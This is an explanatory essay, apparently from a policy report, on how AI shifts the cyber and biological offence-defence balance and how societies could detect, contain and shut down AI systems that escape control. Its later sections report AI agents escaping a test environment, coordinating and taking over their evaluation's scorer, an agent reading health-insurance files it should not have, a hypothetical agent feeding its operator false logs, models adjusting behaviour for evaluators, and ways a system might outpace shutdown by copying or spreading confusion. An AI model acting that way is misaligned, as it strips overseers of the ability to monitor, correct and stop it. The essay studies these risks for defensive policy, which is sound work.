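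AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and has much better security, with no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken control in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. The simulation had taken five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

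These results need some discounting. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. More importantly, the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to alarms. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The results are therefore most worrying for organisations with nobody monitoring their networks, which plausibly include many small hospitals and local councils.

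The speed of improvement may matter more than any single result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. In the two years a defence might take to put in place, the tasks attackers' models can complete would become eight times as long with a doubling time of eight months, or 34 times as long with one of 4.7 months.

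### Early access for defenders

The same skills can help defenders if defenders get them first. In April 2026, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said on the launch page that such capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely. In June, it extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

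OpenAI launched its equivalent, Daybreak, in May. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), the system works out how someone might attack a piece of software, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes repairs. By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it.

Early access seems to work well where a company repairs its own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with an earlier model. Businesses using a public Anthropic model on their own software fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and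 mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before.

Machines can also do much of the repair work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, seven teams built systems to find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average task cost about $152. However, the organisers designed the contest so they could check the repairs automatically, and no overworked volunteer had to approve them.

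Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, depends heavily on such volunteers. Companies build it into their own products, so a flaw in one small project can affect millions of computers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in such projects:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
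| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates. (Not every reported flaw had passed through every earlier stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside review.) In May, Anthropic's count for serious flaws alone was 75 repaired out of 530 reported, or 14 per cent. Six months of effort had produced many more repairs, but had raised the share of reported flaws repaired only slightly, if at all.

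Some critics think the figures overstate Anthropic's success. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his later count of Anthropic's detailed public ledger, in which 1,654 of 7,349 entries were duplicates and only 217 were marked as fixed. The dashboard shows about three times as many repairs, and Anthropic had not explained the difference to the magazine before publication.

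In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic is waiting because attackers could use the details before users install the fixes, which is a good reason. But the delay means outsiders won't learn how useful Glasswing was until some time after they needed to know.

### Why discovery outruns repair

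A company can search for software flaws faster by renting more computers, but some stages of repair don't speed up in the same way. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the fix.

The first of these stages is already overloaded. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down, because a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average and they were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports. Sending them unreviewed findings would leave them to do the review themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. In March, the bug-bounty company HackerOne paused a programme that paid people for finding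 flaws in open-source software, because maintainers could not keep up.

Around the start of September, Garrity recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard. Over the next two months, the models added 11,813 candidates and the maintainers 208 repairs. By a rough calculation, maintainers working at that pace would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reports without a recorded repair, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is less severe because about half of those reports were only a couple of months old, Anthropic misses some repairs, and many reports will turn out to be duplicates or harmless.

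The gap is also visible in Linux, which runs most web servers. Hackaday reports that in mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search its core. The model produced 948 working methods for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, at about $1,300 each. During the ten-day search, other contributors repaired just over 100 flaws of the same kind.

Even a finished repair takes time to reach users. In mid-October, Linux's developers fixed a different flaw, which an attacker could exploit remotely without logging in. At the end of the month, two of the largest companies that distribute Linux still listed their versions as vulnerable, and somebody was apparently already scanning the internet for exposed servers. A coalition of companies and volunteers took two months to coordinate repairs to critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, according to OpenAI's *Patch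 the Planet*.

Much depends on whether attackers would find the same flaws. In the PHP case, a second team discovered them independently, and the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have repeatedly seen this happen with flaws that AI tools identified. The researcher Himanshu Anand says that ten unrelated people can now find the same bug within six weeks, and concludes that the customary 90 days of secrecy before a flaw becomes public no longer protects anybody.

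Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders who repair quickly. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws, and an attacker with a similar model would find 600 of those and 100 others. If the defenders repair everything they found, the attacker can use only the 100 others. If they repair 12 per cent, the attacker can still use about 630.

However, defenders can be reasonably safe without repairing every flaw. Of roughly 95,000 flaws given a public identifier by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. An organisation that fixed those 200 within a day would avoid many attacks. The list is a limited guide to the future, because it includes only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited. Attackers may also have ignored the other flaws because exploiting them used to take weeks of skilled work, and they might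 become less selective at $1,300 per exploit.

### Keeping hospitals and power grids running

Some attacks will succeed, so organisations that people depend on need to be able to work without their computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) sets out advice from the NCSC, which admits that none of it is new. The advice includes testing backups, practising for an incident and being able to isolate infected systems while critical services keep running.

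An older cyberattack, which did not involve AI, shows how much a manual fallback matters. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. They could not have done this if remote controls had replaced the manual switches.

In May 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled appointments across the country. The criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service still took about four months to recover all its servers. A backup that takes months to restore is of limited help to someone waiting for cancer treatment, so the useful measure of a hospital's preparedness is how long it can treat patients without its network and how long it needs to restore it.

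Unlike most defences, paper records and manual switches work equally well however good the attacker's AI becomes. They also don't depend on anyone forecasting a capability in time. But they are expensive, because a hospital has to train staff in procedures they may never need.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to learn how to make a pathogen, obtain the biological material, get the laboratory work right and release the pathogen, which then spreads on its own. AI can most obviously help with the learning, and perhaps with the laboratory work.

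AI clearly helps people write plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts in AISI's research were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. Carrying out a protocol is harder, because cells die and samples get contaminated for reasons no plan covers.

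*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work of producing a virus. Hong's team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it.

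So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.6.

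The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. If AI's ability to coach someone through laboratory work had improved even half as fast as its ability to hack, the result would be badly out of date, though nobody knows whether it has. By the autumn of 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Hong's team also did not test trained biologists, who need less help and might make better use of it.

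### Stopping an engineered pathogen

An attacker who lacks a sample of a dangerous virus can try to order its genetic material from a company that makes DNA. Companies can block such orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which promise to do both, say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. The remaining 20 per cent is a problem because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't make these checks.

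Tests of screening have had mixed results. With the American authorities' knowledge, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 sent the fragments. In 2025 a team at Microsoft found that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Adaptation should work this way, with defenders finding and repairing a weakness before anyone exploits it. This repair was much easier than repairing Linux because only a handful of organisations had to install the update.

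If someone does release a pathogen, the earlier it is detected, the more of the epidemic can be prevented. Laboratories can look for viruses in sewage. The American wastewater programme covered roughly 40 per cent of the population in 2024, but most of its tests are for particular known diseases. To catch an engineered virus, a laboratory would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and notice an unfamiliar sequence becoming more common, which is more expensive. The benefit could be large, because if infections double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier is a sixteenth of the size.

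Vaccines come later. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that would be slow against a fast-spreading disease. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubled every week would reach two million in 100 days, and manufacturers would still have to produce and distribute billions of doses.

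Protective masks are the simplest way to slow the spread in the meantime. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95 per cent of test particles, and the best reusable rubber respirators remove 99.97 per cent and last for years. At an assumed price of $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. They would let people keep hospitals, farms and power stations running during an epidemic, provided the respirators fitted and the workers wore them.

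Germicidal light protects people without any effort on their part. In a 2022 test, lamps emitting far-UVC, ultraviolet light that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, cut airborne bacteria by more than 98 per cent in a room-sized chamber. Results in ordinary buildings have been weaker so far, and people also catch infections in rooms without lamps. A randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance.

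These measures can work together even if each is fairly weak. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that number starts at 3, and that masks prevent 40 per cent of infections, cleaner air prevents 30 per cent of those that remain, and isolating known cases prevents another 25 per cent. The number falls to

3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.95

and the epidemic slowly dies out. If it starts at 6, as it might for an engineered virus, the same measures leave it at 1.9 and the epidemic keeps growing, though far more slowly. The percentages are invented, and the sum assumes that the measures don't overlap.

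### What would shift the balance

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given field. The balance shifts towards defenders when attacks become more expensive or do less harm. Either side can therefore change it by spending money or getting organised, so it is not a fixed property of a technology.

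In cybersecurity, defenders may well have the advantage eventually. A developer has full access to new code, can search it for flaws before releasing it, and needs nobody's permission to repair it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer in the end, after a dangerous period when flaws are easy to find and slow to fix.

The danger during that period depends mostly on how quickly users install repairs. Anand says AI can turn a published repair into a working attack in 30 minutes. Users who take two weeks to install the repair are exposed for almost all of that time, and being better at finding flaws doesn't help them. Automatic updates would help, as would repairs reliable enough that nobody has to check them by hand. Equipment that can't receive updates will stay vulnerable until its owners replace or disconnect it.

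The largest unknown is whether an AI model monitoring a network can reliably detect another model moving through it. If it can, a break-in need not lead to much harm. AISI's test had no such defender, so it does not settle this.

An attacker starts with a bigger advantage when using a pathogen, because it copies itself, as Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors stress. Their argument applies most to treatments that scientists must design for each new disease, and less to masks and clean air, which work against almost any airborne pathogen, including viruses nobody has thought of yet. A country that had stockpiled respirators and fitted its public buildings with good ventilation or germicidal lamps would leave an attacker with much less to gain, whatever the attacker's AI could do.

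Governments can also build these general defences before the adaptation buffer opens. A government could buy the respirators now without any forecast about AI, and they would be just as useful in a natural pandemic. The failure to buy them is therefore harder to excuse, and it makes it harder to believe that defences will be ready in time just because they are cheap and well understood. Someone who rejects a halt because she thinks society can adapt to engineered pathogens should probably check whether society is adapting.

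### Measuring readiness and paying for it

At present she would find that hard to check. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes to measure a country's readiness with indicators of its vulnerability (the conditions that make harm more likely) as well as its capacities to cope and adapt. Some of them are:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; severity of past attacks | Health and density of the population; presence of terrorist groups |
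| Coping capacity | Incident response; how widely people install security updates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medical supplies |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; protection of infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term health planning |

A trial run on Australia identified weaknesses in several areas, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. It did not produce an overall score because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare Australia with, no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and no obvious way to weight the indicators.

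The biological half relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, but such scores can mislead. In 2019 the index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic, and the United States then recorded more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. It had excellent laboratories and plenty of money, but the index could not predict whether officials would use them well or whether people would follow their advice.

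A government would learn more about its defences by testing them than by listing its assets. It could measure how many hours hospitals take to install an urgent security patch after its release, or how long a power company can operate by hand. It could also plant a harmless genetic sequence in sewage and see how soon anyone notices. Drills like these are unpopular because people can fail them, but they are worth running because failures reveal weaknesses.

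RAND (2026) proposes in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI, and argues that the present wait-and-see approach has failed to strengthen institutions. It is hard to hold a government to such a goal unless somebody measures progress towards it. Bengio and colleagues found existing efforts uneven and largely untested, and explained that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) repeat this explanation in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, noting that technology companies have used the term in arguments against regulation.

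Companies have nevertheless made the largest recent promises. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion over six months to help water companies, electricity suppliers, local governments and others with few security staff. Much of this is subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, so the figure depends partly on OpenAI's prices, and a water company can't use that access to replace an obsolete pump controller. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for its model, mostly for finding flaws, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups to support the people who were already struggling to fix them.

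The OpenAI Foundation has separately pledged $1 billion in grants and appointed a head of AI resilience. Granted AI, a site that covers grants, reports that the money is also for health research, mental health and the effects of AI on jobs, so only part of it will go to defences like those described here. By contrast, in August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines. These were the fastest type of vaccine to develop in the Covid-19 pandemic.

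The three company and foundation pledges total about $2.1 billion at face value. Charles Jones used a model to estimate that the United States alone could justify spending $300 billion a year to reduce existential risk from AI. The pledges amount to less than 1 per cent of that figure, although it covers far more than defences against hackers and epidemics.

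## Preparing for loss of control

Defences against human hackers would also hinder an AI system acting on its own, but someone would still have to find and stop it, possibly without help from the company that built it.

An AI system could escape human control within days, and people would have to respond as they would to an accident or an attack. People could also lose influence slowly, through gradual disempowerment, as companies and governments hand more of their work to AI. An emergency team with the power to switch off a data centre might help with a sudden escape, but not with gradual disempowerment, because the AI systems would be doing what their owners asked and no single event would trigger a response.

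### Noticing an escape and tracing it

The developer is usually best placed to notice an escape, because it tests its models before release and monitors them afterwards. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on this testing and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. The tests have a known weakness. Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Open-weight models may not be monitored at all.

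Officials also need to know how bad an incident has to be before they treat it as an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by severity. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 covers repeated ones that follow a pattern. Level 4 includes deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. July's attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It harmed a company, which suggests level 4, but it began in a test, and the scale mostly covers incidents in deployed systems. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials might have to argue about definitions while the system is still running.

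Investigators then have to work out which model was responsible, who was running it, and whether a person told it to attack. The response depends on what they find. A system that has merely malfunctioned needs an automatic cut-off and then a repair, but if it is working against its operators, any restrictions have to stay in place until somebody has verified that it is gone. A mistake could be dangerous when two countries are involved. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in.

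Governments have made some plans. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. RAND runs exercises in which participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national technical committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Plans and exercises can save time by settling in advance who calls whom, but officials also need some means of stopping the system.

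### Containment and shutdown

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps that Americans could take against an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, ordered from the most precise to the most destructive.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
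| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem |
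| 6. Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system can use computers abroad |

Their main example shows how the early steps could fail without a superhuman opponent. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The developer cannot control the adapted agent or shut it down. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates more accounts for itself. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

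Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough in such a case. If the companies refused to act, officials' realistic option would be to seek a court order, which takes time. Even a prompt cut might achieve little, because in two recent events backup supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials could also struggle to find the right building, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller sites could run one.

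Several of these problems look fixable. A legislature could name the official who may order a shutdown, require data centres to have someone on call at all hours, and make sure the order covers the generators. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision.

Better laws would help less with step 5. Suppose cutting a system off requires 20 network companies to act, and each has a 95 per cent chance of acting in time. The chance that all of them do is 36 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because a capable system might cause some of the failures by deceiving or threatening the people involved.

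A shutdown also has to outpace copying. If each running copy of a system starts *r* new copies a day on average, and the authorities then shut down a fraction *s* of all the copies each day, the number of copies falls only when

(1 + r)(1 − s) < 1

If each copy starts one new copy a day, the authorities must find and stop more than half of all the copies every day. If it takes ten days to start one, stopping about 9 per cent a day is enough. Checks on who rents powerful chips would slow copying, and companies can introduce them long before an emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down a system is unlikely to work if it can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

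Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has explored three last resorts against a rogue AI system that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to counter the system. The pulse could ruin the electronics that hospitals and water companies depend on, and the specialised AI would have to be trustworthy even though another AI had just escaped control. The Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that an internet shutdown would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. He says that an AI system that had taken over the internet would in effect be holding people to ransom.

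These figures make the decision very hard to make in time. Suppose a shutdown would kill a million people and an AI takeover would kill all eight billion. On expected deaths alone, the authorities should order the shutdown as soon as the chance of a takeover passes 1 in 8,000. But an official who followed that rule would almost always kill a million people to stop a takeover that was not going to happen. Any real official would wait for much stronger evidence, and by then the shutdown might no longer work.

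Adaptation can make this choice easier by making a shutdown less deadly. Paper records and manual switches that protect hospitals and power grids from hackers would also let a government survive a shutdown ordered on a false alarm. Smaller and earlier shutdowns help for the same reason. Closing one data centre for a day on weak evidence would cost a company some revenue, so officials could be wrong quite often without doing serious harm.

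### Recovery

After an ordinary cyberattack, an organisation restores its data from a backup and changes its passwords. A developer that had lost control of a model would also have to check whether the model had tampered with its own training, the company's software or its successors. If staff normally used that model for such checks, they would need another tool, such as an older model kept offline, and enough engineers who could still do the work themselves.

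Recovery seems to get less attention than the earlier stages. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, with no separate heading for recovery. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If they do, organisations will routinely have to recover from them, so giving recovery less attention may be a mistake.

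### Christiano on why a shutdown is harder than it sounds

In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano explained why he doubts that someone could just switch off an AI to stop a takeover, which is many people's first response to the idea. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person fighting the American military. In the published text of the lectures (Christiano and Wiblin), he says the risk of a takeover within three years is high. He thinks it would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hopes it is much lower because they won't. He told an interviewer (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*)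 that the risk over the next year is nearer 10 per cent than 1. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. A third of 50 per cent is about 17 per cent, so his numbers are at least roughly consistent. They are still his own judgement, and he says there is no model or set of past cases to derive them from.

Christiano argues that shutting down an AI system would not be easy, mostly because people might not cooperate. Governments, companies and the public want different things, and the system could exploit this by recruiting human allies or setting groups against each other. If a government then took drastic action, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. In Christiano's example, an ordinary person would not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.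 A shutdown would need the cooperation of soldiers, judges and network engineers, who would be similarly unsure.

People would also have reasons to keep the system running. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that it is risky to stop using AI while other companies and countries carry on. He adds in the Patel interview that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back, somebody might well steal it. Time could also be short, since in one of his scenarios AI goes from having moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months. He wants to slow down now because he suspects that "our brakes are not good enough" already.

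The argument about confusion is the most convincing part, because it works even if the AI is not much cleverer than people. Political opponents already accuse one another of inventing emergencies to gain power. They would have much to argue about if a shutdown order closed banks and hospitals, and an AI system might need to do little more than encourage the dispute.

The argument is weaker on how AI systems would gain enough power to win an open conflict. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that the incidents of 2026 are serious but doubts that they are precursors of AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest, and that they should concentrate on poorly controlled AI in military settings, partly because national security officials are likely to dismiss dramatic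 takeover stories.

Steckler quotes a scenario from Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In it, AI agents first come to run an AI company and the development of its future models. Governments and armies may by then depend fully on those models, which would make a takeover possible. A swarm of agents would then not have to defeat an independent army, so the difficulty of defeating one only partly answers Cotra's scenario. It is a better answer to the claim that a takeover could happen next year, because armed forces would have to hand over a great deal of control before then.

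### Response times in two incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how quickly people respond when an AI agent does something it should not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

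The victim noticed and told the public within days, OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems four days later, and outside investigators published reports in August. The earlier stages went badly, as OpenAI failed to keep the agents isolated as it had intended and identified them only a week after the attack had ended. The attack stopped on 13 July, but this can hardly have been because OpenAI knew what its agents were doing and decided to stop them.

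Nobody could have supervised those agents by reading what they wrote. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages and files would need about eight days without sleep. Other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring, and developers would have to make sure those systems were reliable too.

The other incident caused less alarm, but the response was much slower. On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. If AI goes from moderate to superhuman within a few months, as in Christiano's scenario, a delay like that could use up most of the time available to respond.

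A delay of that kind can occur because the developer does not know what its agent has done, which calls for better monitoring, or because it knows and says nothing, which calls for a legal deadline. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Such a deadline does not make developers discover incidents sooner, and may even make them less keen to look.

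Neither incident was a full loss of control, since people could still stop the agents once they knew about them. The Medicare case doesn't look much like a takeover attempt either, because the agent gained little power by reading files it should not have seen.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer match. The agents escaped their test environment, coordinated and ended up controlling the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to the lectures describes this as almost the path a takeover attempt would follow, with two main steps missing: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large omissions. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, which is a much narrower goal than power over people.

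The dispute is about whether a more capable system would go further. Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that taking over the scoring is one way to get them. A system that expected people to reverse its success would then have a reason to stop them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he describes the harm from the 2026 incidents as very small, but says similar behaviour by very powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

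In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds this plausible but lists several milder outcomes. The system might stop once it got its reward, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became too hard to undo. The July attack is compatible with either view, but it counts against the belief that agents would never coordinate against their developer's restrictions unless a person told them to.

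### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system escapes or rebels. Economies and states now serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but their votes are easier to ignore when nobody needs their work.

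Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. The loss of influence might then go as follows:

1. Companies replace their staff, because those that don't lose customers to those that do.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so companies pay less attention to what ordinary people want to buy.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI companies and need fewer officials and soldiers, so it becomes safer for them to disregard the public.
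4. Those who profit from AI use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

Each decision in this sequence can be sensible for whoever makes it. The problem is also hard to confine to one part of society, because economic power can bring political influence, which can then be used to change the economic rules.

Russell's remarks in the Hindustan Times support the first two steps. He calls it a fallacy that there will always be new jobs, because once machines do both physical and mental work, it is unclear what people would have left to sell.

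The political step is less certain. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, which fits the theory, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive when the state no longer depends on people's labour. However, Norway still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not need them for either job.

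Someone could also object that people would still own the AI, so power would move to a small group of humans rather than away from humanity. But Kulveit and his co-authors' argument applies to the owners too. An owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who let the AI decide, so the owners who remained might have little real control. How much control they lost would depend on how strong the competition was. An owner with no serious rival could stay in charge, which would be a different kind of disaster for everyone else.

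This difference in causes can lead to opposite policies. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, who worries most about gradual disempowerment by a handful of powerful companies. Casper supports a pause in AI development, and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Someone who mainly fears an AI escaping would consider that research among the most important work there is, but Casper thinks it helps the companies he is worried about. He would rather use taxes and regulation to keep them in check.

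### Whether competition would erode the remedies

A government could forbid AI systems to make certain decisions alone, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, imprison someone or cut off a family's benefits. Competition threatens these limits more in the military than in a welfare office, which has no foreign rival to take its customers if it is slow. The main threat to a ban in a welfare office is budget cuts. Presidents Trump and Xi have agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but each side will be tempted to cheat if faster machines win battles, and neither can easily inspect the other's command system.

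Human review is a weaker measure, because an organisation can keep reviewers who no longer check decisions properly. Someone who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Review is also harder to justify when the AI is accurate. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of these mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the correct decisions. The total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 248, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would stop using the reviewer.

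But her job exists partly so that somebody understands the system and could stop it. She could do that better by examining a small sample of decisions thoroughly, with the authority to suspend the whole system if she found something wrong. This would also be much cheaper than glancing at everything, so companies would have less reason to abandon it.

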